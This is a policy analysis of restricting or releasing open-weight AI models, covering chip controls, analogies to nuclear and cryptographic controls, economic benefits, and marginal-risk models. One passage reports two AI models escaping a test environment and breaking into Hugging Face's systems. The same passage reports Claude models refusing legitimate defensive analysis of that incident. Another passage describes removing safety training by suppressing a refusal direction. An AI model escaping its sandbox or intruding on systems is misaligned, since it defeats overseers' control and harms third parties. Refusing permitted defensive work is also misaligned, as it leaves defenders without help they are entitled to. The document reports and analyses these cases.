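If weights are hard to control once published, a government might control the chips used to produce them. Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They argue that computing power is the easiest input to regulate because it can be detected, withheld and counted, and its supply chain is concentrated. Chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment in one way, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each type of dual-use item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

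On the other hand, chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them in the same way. Enriching uranium to bomb grade also reveals a good deal about a country's intentions, while a data centre full of chips could have many purposes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and predicts that Chinese companies may eventually be able to make their own.

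Rising efficiency is a deeper problem. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the computing power needed for a given AI capability. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* reports that the amount of AI computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms also halved the computing needed for one image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If both trends applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, matching it three years later would cost about $2.2 million. This is only an illustration, because image recognition is an old and narrow test, but it shows how quickly restricting access to computing power can become less effective.

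The nuclear comparison has some of this problem too, since the centrifuge made enrichment cheaper. But some attempted shortcuts fail. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton recounts that an American programme to enrich uranium with lasers ended after 27 years and more than $2 billion.

Gains in computing efficiency also help the leading developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of capability, from a performance effect, which lets the developers with the most computing power reach a higher one. A chip shortage may push Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, but IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* argues that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would put import tariffs on AI chips. So chip controls can keep a country behind the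 frontier without keeping any particular capability away from it for long.

Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, also gets round chip controls. Enriched uranium can't be copied this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet the best Chinese models are not far behind. Anthropic attributes this to talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation. It has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells the models that rivals copy. Still, distillation clearly weakens any control that covers only chips.

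A weaker model can also make up some of the difference by doing more computing each time someone uses it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a small downloadable Qwen model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers had it generate and combine many attempts. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if performance comes to depend more on computing during use, having the weights matters somewhat less. Both points seem right. The extra computing brings open models closer to closed ones, but it mainly helps people who can pay for it.

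*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adds small, hidden and decentralised models to the developments that weaken controls built around large data centres. Sastry and colleagues largely accept that such controls become less effective over time. They recommend using the delay these controls provide to build defences, which is more realistic than hoping to keep a capability scarce. Once someone publishes a model's weights, chip controls hinder only users who need a great deal of computing power to run it.

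### The nuclear and cryptographic analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the practice. Many of these works don't rely on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between states, and others use nuclear history to find out what would not work for AI. For example, the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy is a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. Sastry and colleagues add that the nuclear regime, whatever its faults, is a working example of global control over a technology that many people want.

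AI Frontiers gives the best case against the nuclear analogy. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and it has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium. Its strategic value also rises gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment to bomb grade, but no setting on an AI model separates peaceful use from harmful use. These objections rule out simply copying the IAEA, but they don't refute the narrower claim that governments can watch a few very large training projects, which still depend on scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide.

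People who favour openness usually prefer the cryptographic analogy. Security engineer Alec Muffett argues in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that attempts to lock up weights will fail, as earlier attempts did with Unix source code, encryption and pirated music. Just Security likewise expects export controls on open models to be porous, and notes that the Biden administration's controls covered only closed weights.

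*Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, offers more recent evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations. Within weeks, two security firms reported comparable results on the same code, using several older open models together. R Street concludes that restricting one model doesn't contain the capability. This is a serious point, but it is easier to find flaws in code where Mythos has already found them than to find them first. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a similar advantage, because they knew that a bomb was possible.

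The legal side of the cryptographic analogy is weaker. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the reasoning in the Bernstein and Junger cases doesn't extend to weights, because weights are mainly instructions to a machine rather than a way for people to exchange ideas. He supports open models and isn't arguing for restricting them. He also accepts that the First Amendment could protect some releases, such as one meant as a protest against regulation.

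The analogy is also imperfect because a strong cipher mostly protects its user, while a model that finds software flaws can help its user defend one system and attack another. Criminals benefit from ciphers too, but a cipher doesn't break into anything. The history of cryptography is therefore better evidence that technology spreads despite controls than that its spread is harmless.

The nuclear analogy fits best while a developer is training a model, because training depends on scarce equipment. Once the developer publishes the model, anyone can copy the file, so the cryptography analogy fits better.

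### What three cases cannot prove

The table has six rows and only three fields, so it can't separate the effects of the variables. Nuclear weapons combined scarce materials, government ownership and obvious destructive power, and any of these might explain why controls lasted. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case turned out, so it's easy to choose variables that fit. Hatz reports similar warnings from other researchers, who note that we can't rerun history with governments making different choices.

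The historical record is also biased toward secrets that were later revealed. The public knows about GCHQ's early work on public-key cryptography because GCHQ eventually disclosed it. A secret that governments have kept wouldn't appear in the table, so the table may understate how well secrecy works.

Harris argues instead that governments have accepted limits on their own use of dual-use technology when the risk to human life was clear, as after Hiroshima, and have otherwise wanted something in return. This explanation has little to do with inputs or lead times. Cyber weapons have caused plenty of damage but have not led to similar restraint, perhaps because by 2015 they had not directly killed anyone. If Harris is right, how well governments control AI may depend less on chips and weight files than on whether they come to agree about the danger.

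## What the public gains from open weights

Keeping a model's weights closed may prevent harm, but it also gives up whatever people would have done with them. That loss is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models, so advocates often borrow figures from open-source software. For example, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations told the EU in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, and that this added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the European economy. Software is an imperfect guide, though, because nobody can read and repair weights as programmers do source code.

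### Prices and competition

Open weights let many companies sell access to the same model. In 2025 customers could buy access to GPT-5 only from OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, but 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. From May to September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and open ones cost 23 cents. The open models scored about 90 per cent as well as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 87 per cent cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores. Three of the second paper's four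 authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to both kinds.

Nagle and Yue then estimated that spending would fall by about 70 per cent if everyone using a closed model switched to an open one wherever an open one was both cheaper and better on tests. They scaled this up to a saving of $24.8 billion a year for the whole market. They also estimated that if open models disappeared, their users would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year to use the cheapest closed models of equal quality.

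The second figure is a better measure of what open models were providing in 2025. The first rests on the assumption that test scores capture nearly everything buyers care about, and Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that it leaves out the cost of switching. Buyers could also get some of the saving from newer, cheaper closed models. Both figures are extrapolated from a marketplace that handles about 1 per cent of spending, and Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. But neither figure includes what people gain by adapting open models or learning from them, which Nagle and Yue think could be worth even more.

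The saving is probably larger now. Open models handled about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025 and 69 per cent in a June 2026 snapshot by Tunguz, a venture investor. Business Standard (2026) reports that the five models that processed the most tokens that month were all open, although open models did not lead in the number of requests.

If a company saves a dollar by moving from a closed model to an open one, the closed developer loses that dollar, so the saving alone is not a gain to the public. The public gains when low prices let people do things they couldn't otherwise afford, or when competition pushes developers to improve. Somebody still has to pay for training and, as with the radio station, everyone would rather somebody else did. According to Mozilla, open models account for about a third of use but only 4 per cent of revenue.

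Some companies fund open models because they make money in other ways. In July 2026, more than 150 companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter arguing that open weights increase competition and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. Nvidia sells chips to people who run free models, cloud companies rent those chips out, and many of the start-ups that signed would spend less on models by using open ones. OpenAI and Google also signed, although their best models are closed. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but it opposes banning their release.

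Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* names Anthropic as one of the main opponents of open models. Anthropic sells closed models and did not sign the letter. But on the narrower question of blanket bans, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies oppose them.

### Adaptation and privacy

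People download open models in enormous numbers. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and counted more than two billion downloads by March 2026. About three-quarters were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, small enough for a good personal computer. The count includes automated and repeated downloads, so it is better evidence of interest than of benefit. (Lambert also campaigns for more investment in American open models.)

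Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's open Qwen models, the Centre for Future Generations reports. Open weights let a small country adapt a model to its languages without waiting for a foreign company to support them. How much Singaporeans gain depends on how well the best hosted models already serve them, and counting adapted models doesn't measure that. But translation doesn't seem to need the strongest models. Of the 12 uses that Demirer and colleagues compared on OpenRouter, translation relied on the lowest-scoring models.

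A downloaded model can also run without sending anyone's data to another company. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them. Her case is the most persuasive example of a benefit that hosted access can't easily provide, because she would have to trust the host. But Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Hospitals and banks have a milder version of the dissident's privacy problem, and Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical work.

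Self-hosting a model takes effort. SlashData surveyed developers for Mozilla in May 2026 and found that 79 per cent of those adding AI to their applications used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. But only 51 per cent of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The gap was widest at large companies, and developers said they struggled with deployment and maintenance.

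### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders can normally see only a hosted model's answers. Researchers who want to see how the model produces them, or to change its internal workings and watch what happens, need the weights or special access.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that 13 downloadable chat models each relied on a single pattern of internal activity to refuse requests. When they suppressed the pattern, the models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This helped explain why safety training is so fragile, but it also gave everyone an easy way to undo that training. The Centre for Future Generations notes that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are now on Hugging Face.

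For the riskiest models, the centre suggests that instead of open release, developers could let approved researchers download the weights or run experiments in a closed environment without receiving the file. Either option would support much of this work, but the developer or another gatekeeper would choose the researchers and might reject those most likely to embarrass it. Older open models are enough for many questions about how language models work, but a safety problem that appears only in the most capable models must be studied in those models.

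Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from security. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face worked out what had happened with help from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A closed developer could offer verified defenders a version that refuses less, so the case doesn't prove that defenders need open weights. But having them let Hugging Face respond to an emergency without asking anyone for permission.

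### Losing a hosted model overnight

A company that builds on a hosted model can lose access to the model if the developer retires it or a government orders a shutdown, but a copy of an open-weight model on the company's own machines would keep working. R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, points to June 2026, when the US government took two Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days. It argues that customers in Jakarta or Nairobi won't rely on a technology that Washington can switch off.

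Krikorian (2026) argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the power to cut someone off comes from the contract for a hosted service, so it reaches only a developer's own customers. The people who worry governments most can turn to a foreign open model instead, if a good enough one exists. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed Nvidia's letter and backs open-source AI.

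The Centre for Future Generations gives the best reply to the sovereignty argument. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a European government that adopts them replaces one foreign dependency with another. Mistral, the leading European developer, is 6 to 12 months behind and charges more per token. R Street itself notes that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models.

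Dependence on open weights is the less serious of these two kinds, however, because China can refuse to release its next model but can't take back the last one, so users have time to find a replacement. They also need data centres to run the model. The EU has only about 5 or 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75 per cent in the United States. A country that rents American data centres to run Chinese weights hasn't gained much independence.

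Krikorian advises developers who use a closed model to keep an open one ready as a backup. The backup doesn't have to be the best model available. A tax office that loses its usual model for 18 days mostly needs a replacement that can keep answering letters. Sovereignty is therefore a strong argument for having good open models, but a weaker one for opening the most capable models. The main exceptions are military and cyber defence, where a weaker model may be no use against an opponent with a better one.

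### Who holds the power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 per cent of US companies' use of AI models through APIs, though its author works for Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models. Brookings, which has a range of funders and does not sell AI models, worries that a few dominant closed developers would shape regulation to keep competitors out.

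Open weights seem to bring in more developers. By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open models on OpenRouter and 10 of closed ones. But a few companies dominate open models too. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new adaptations on Hugging Face started from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lambert and Brand. Alibaba has less power over those users than a host would, since it can't cut them off, but they still rely on it for the next version.

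Krikorian thinks control is moving to the software around the model, which determines what an AI assistant can see, remember and do. If so, a company could use a free model and still lock in its customers by keeping their data and history in its own system. Open weights would then be only part of a remedy.

Open weights probably take power from AI companies more reliably than from governments, where the effect is harder to judge. When a company hosts a model, the state can demand users' data from that one company. People who run open weights on their own computers avoid this. But a company can also refuse to serve a secret police force, and nobody can stop that force from running a model it has downloaded.

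### Separating the newest models from the rest

Most of this evidence concerns open models in general, while a restriction would usually apply only to the most capable. If a government blocks the release of one new model, people can still use older open models, and many can pay for hosted access to the new one. The loss is only what the new weights would have added, for as long as nobody else releases an equivalent:

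**loss = (yearly value with the new weights − yearly value with the best remaining option) × years until an equivalent open model appears**

Suppose open models save their users $1 billion a year, near the top of Nagle and Yue's range for actual savings, and one new release would increase that by a fifth. In early 2025, open models took about 13 weeks to match the best closed ones. If an equivalent open model appeared after the same delay, blocking the release would cost about $50 million. Using the potential saving of $24.8 billion instead gives about $1.2 billion. The one-fifth increase is invented, and the calculation leaves out research, privacy and independence, so neither result is an estimate. But it shows why nobody should count the whole value of open models as the cost of restricting one. A rule that delayed every release would impose its cost with each generation.

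How much a new release adds depends on the task. In late 2025, nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index where the best scored above 0.7, which suggests that most work doesn't need the newest model. But much of the potential saving that Nagle and Yue estimated came from half a dozen of the strongest open models of 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, so older models couldn't have provided all of it.

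Competition also depends on how close open models are to the frontier. Closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so open models probably affect mainly what they charge for new ones. An open model that is two years behind does little to limit the price of the latest closed one.

Open models' lag matters most in programming and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* gives scores of 83.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 67.9 per cent for the best open model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of such work. Programming accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter use, so opening a better model could bring substantial gains. But the same skills help people break into computers, so the releases that would add the most value may also be among the most dangerous.

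*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. This is weak evidence that openness matters, but it doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad, because investors might expect open models to bring either faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe.

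## Criteria for restricting a capability

The harm and benefit of releasing a model both depend on what people can do with its weights that they could not already do with search engines, textbooks, existing software and other models. A model released a year after its rivals can therefore carry much less marginal risk than an equally capable model released earlier.

### Measuring marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, one kind of misuse at a time. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor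 and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of open models against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that the gaps didn't make those studies wrong, but did leave them insufficient to show an added risk.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached opposite results. One was fake sexual images of real people, where they judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. People made such images with Photoshop long before AI, but now anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill can then use the result on a laptop. Guardrails are easy to remove, and there were already real victims.

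In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same AI models, and there was no evidence that criminals had automated the work with open models. The conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Those assumptions are much harder to make after Anthropic's Mythos, because estimates of marginal risk go out of date as new models replace the ones they were based on.

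Analysts can also express the difference misleadingly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. To get absolute numbers, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate every step of a harmful scenario without AI, then estimates each step again with AI. This should work better for online fraud, which happens every day, than for biological attacks, which have been very rare.

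Kapoor and colleagues say that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### What helps attackers and what helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defensive knowledge can help an attack. Grover, a model built at the University of Washington, is an example of the third concern because it could both write fake news and detect it. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter fake articles the same way.

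Publication helps defenders more if it tells them something new and gets more people working on a fix. But many misuses of AI have no easy fix. For example, criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change. Publication also helps less when the defender is a large technology company with its own AI researchers, who would probably have found the same insight anyway.

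The parts of a release help different attackers. A scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled attackers who couldn't quite have reached it alone, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who can't afford the training. So a developer may have good reason to publish a paper but withhold the weights.

Even for one kind of attack, whether attackers or defenders benefit more can change as both sides become more capable. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both, extra investment by the two sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. For example, a wall along half a border does little to stop invaders, who can go round it until it covers the whole border.

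Suppose a software program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that the defender has missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only the attacker finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If a new model raises the share of flaws that attackers and defenders each find from 10 to 50 per cent, the number of exploitable flaws nearly triples. If a later model raises it from 50 to 99 per cent, almost none are left. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the end point as a defender who has found every flaw. Real defenders also have to repair the flaws and get users to install the fixes, while programmers keep writing new flaws, so the dangerous period in between could last a long time. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect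 this pattern everywhere, and doubt that it holds for missile defence. It probably doesn't hold for pathogens either, since finding one dangerous variant does little to protect people from the next.

### When one misuse is enough

Comparing the average attacker with the average defender makes less sense if a single misuse could kill millions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

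Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would refrain, but a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use one even if they suffered greatly for it. If they are one person in a million, a group of a thousand people has about a one in a thousand chance of including one, while a group of 100 million includes about a hundred. Anyone can use a published capability, so the size of the group matters more than the character of its typical member.

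Bostrom adds that the more damage a single incident does, the less easy it has to be to cause before it endangers the world. He leaves open whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

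The argument justifies caution about some capabilities, but it doesn't show that secrecy would work. In Bostrom's story, Leo Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and scientists abroad find the secret anyway. Sometimes another step toward a weapon is easier to control. Bostrom suggests, for example, having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. The argument is also easy to overuse. Someone who uses it to justify restricting a particular model should be able to describe how users could get from the model's answers to mass deaths.

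### A model of who is delayed

Commey combines several of these considerations in a mathematical model with three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a hosted model using its answers or use a foreign model. Opportunists misuse whatever is cheap and easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers who protect systems.

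A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or admits only approved users.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and everyone else gets the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards switched on by default.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them at once with few safeguards.

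When a capability is restricted, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, so its chance of success next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. The baseline rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

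In the model, restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates the imbalance is modest. Adversaries have a substitute for 73 per cent of the future and defenders for 67 per cent, with later years given less weight.

The second result concerns how much capability a release adds by a given date. Release helps a group only if it would still have been without a substitute, so:

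**capability added = usefulness to the group × e^(−rate × years)**

In the model, there is a 61 per cent chance that a sophisticated adversary already has a substitute after one year of restriction, so release adds 0.39 of the capability on average. Release adds 0.50 for defenders and nearly all of the capability for opportunists, who have almost no way to get a substitute. The table applies the formula to other dates, with the capability assumed to be equally useful to everyone.

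| Years after the decision | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | nearly 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | nearly 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | nearly 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | nearly 1 |

The paper's own baseline makes the capability slightly more useful to adversaries than to defenders, which narrows the one-year figures to 0.43 and 0.47.

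### Why this does not settle the choice

Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries in every row of the table, which sounds like an argument for release. But suppose that a unit of capability lets defenders prevent exactly as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. After one year, release is then ahead by 0.11. If opportunists as a group do more than about 11 per cent as much harm with the capability as sophisticated adversaries do, that lead is gone. (This leaves out the wider benefits of open weights, which could restore it.)

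Different substitution rates can also reverse which side gains more from release. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. In another, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders but still gain more from release because they get five times as much use out of the capability.

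The full model adds a one-time loss for releases that nobody can recall. At the baseline, where rates favour defenders, safeguarded open weights score −1.11 and controlled access scores −1.46 (higher is better, but the units have no meaning outside the model). The score for safeguarded open weights includes an assumed irreversible loss of 0.38. Even at these rates, nearly doubling that loss to about 0.73 would be enough to put controlled access ahead, with everything else unchanged.

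Safeguards matter at least as much. In the baseline, minimally restricted weights score −1.96, well below controlled access, while weights released with safeguards score above it. Commey accepts that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but assumes that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's protective value to defenders by 13 per cent.

The 62 per cent figure is probably too high for long-lived releases. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the altered model. Safeguards may therefore deter opportunists for the first few weeks and do much less after that, but the model behind the figure holds their effect constant.

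When a sophisticated adversary already has an adequate substitute for a capability, restricting it takes nothing away from that adversary. Commey shows that restriction then makes sense only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users give up.

### What the parameter scans found

Nobody knows the true values of the model's thirteen inputs, so Commey ran it on 2,048 combinations of values. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. At the baseline values, the defender-first window narrowly beat safeguarded open weights.

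These percentages are shares of input combinations, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range allowed for each input. Controlled access was best in only 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges, but this rose to 32.3 per cent with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4 per cent.

To show which inputs matter, the table gives the share of cases in which controlled access was best when each input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

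| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Extra benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a large loss under controlled access, such as a compromised provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed of adversaries relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The paper's title asks who is delayed, but in this model the answer depends much more on opportunistic misuse than on the speed of substitution. If the model is roughly right, a review that considered only how soon foreign intelligence services could catch up would be studying the wrong group.

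The results also depended a good deal on how much protection widespread participation by defenders added. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 26.8 per cent of cases when it added little, and in 60.4 per cent when it added a lot.

### Weak points in the model

The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, one of the most likely substitutes is a rival's open model, which reaches everyone on the same day. On the model's assumption, there is a 30 per cent chance that after one year an adversary has the capability and a defender doesn't. If both groups mostly relied on the same public releases, that could fall to 11 per cent with the same average rates. Since the model treats large gaps between attackers and defenders as especially harmful, it probably makes restriction look worse than it is. A rival's open release would also reach opportunists,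 so they wouldn't remain without a substitute for years.

A constant rate also poorly describes how competitors catch up. It implies an 8 per cent chance that a sophisticated adversary finds a substitute in the first month, and a 15 per cent chance that it still has none after two years. If rivals tend to match a model after a fairly predictable number of months, nearly all of the delay from restriction comes before that point.

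Another simplification is that a group either has the capability or doesn't. Commey acknowledges that a substitute may be good enough to find software flaws but not to break into a network on its own. A group may also lack the hardware to run a model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 AI chips, so a small hospital that downloaded it would have gained very little. The baseline also assumes that a typical defender waits well over a year under controlled access, which fits a model shared with a few partners better than one that any company can subscribe to.

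The most serious limitation is that the model takes the loss from a catastrophe as an input. The main scan varies the irreversible loss from safeguarded release between 0.15 and 0.65, a factor of about four. Experts on bird flu research disagreed about the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic by a factor of at least 100,000. The scan's upper limit is also below 0.73, the loss at which controlled access would become better than safeguarded weights if the other inputs stayed at their baseline values. So the finding that control is seldom best is weak evidence about an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic.

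The discount rate adds to this problem. Commey uses 35 per cent a year and doesn't vary it in the scans. At that rate, harm two years away counts for half as much as harm today, and harm ten years away for about 3 per cent. That rate may suit software flaws, which defenders can fix, but it is hard to justify for weights that will still be in circulation in ten years, unless the one-time loss already includes all the later damage.

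The model is still useful because it shows which facts an argument for or against release depends on. Commey presents it as a framework for comparison, not as a verdict on any particular AI model.

### The small-steps objection

A more general problem with marginal risk is that if every developer compares its new model with the ones already available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising. If ten releases each raise the yearly risk of a serious attack by 10 per cent, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high as it began.

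A LessWrong post titled *marginal risk is bs* makes the point with three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 96 per cent with any two of them and 99.2 per cent with all three, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

By October 2025, at least six developers' safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause, but required the company to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Williams and colleagues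 remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

They also doubt that the added risk would be small. The risk from criminals stays the same only if they know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. Accidents differ from misuse because they increase with the number of people using unsafe models.

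*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release against the previous one, because open weights can't be recalled. By the same reasoning, a hosted model that its owner could still shut down does less to justify an open release than equivalent weights already on thousands of computers.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that it is still the right comparison for a single decision. Even if the total risk is high, withholding a new model protects almost nobody when the same capability is already free to download, and it denies users whatever else the model offers.

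Another reply is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers often don't make clear whether they are comparing a model with a world that has only 2023-level technology or with the most dangerous models now available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline. A fixed baseline would reveal a gradual rise in risk. But used alone, it would eventually attribute the whole effect of AI since 2023 to every new model, including models that add nothing to it.

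Shevlane and Dafoe go further and reject the excuse that someone else will publish anyway. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The same reasoning applies to Commey's model, in which the rate at which adversaries find substitutes includes other developers' releases. A single company has to take those releases as given, but a government writing a rule for every developer can restrict them and should therefore use a lower rate, although it can't assume that foreign developers will follow its rule.

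Reporting two numbers seems best. The first is how much the release adds to what is available today, which indicates what blocking it would achieve. The second is how much it adds to what was available on a fixed earlier date, which indicates whether the total increase has become unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend something close to the second, a periodic review of whether accumulated capabilities have changed the appropriate threshold for release. If the total is too high but the latest release adds little, blocking that release won't help much. Governments and developers would then need a common limit or better defences, which no single company's review can provide.

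### Questions for a release review

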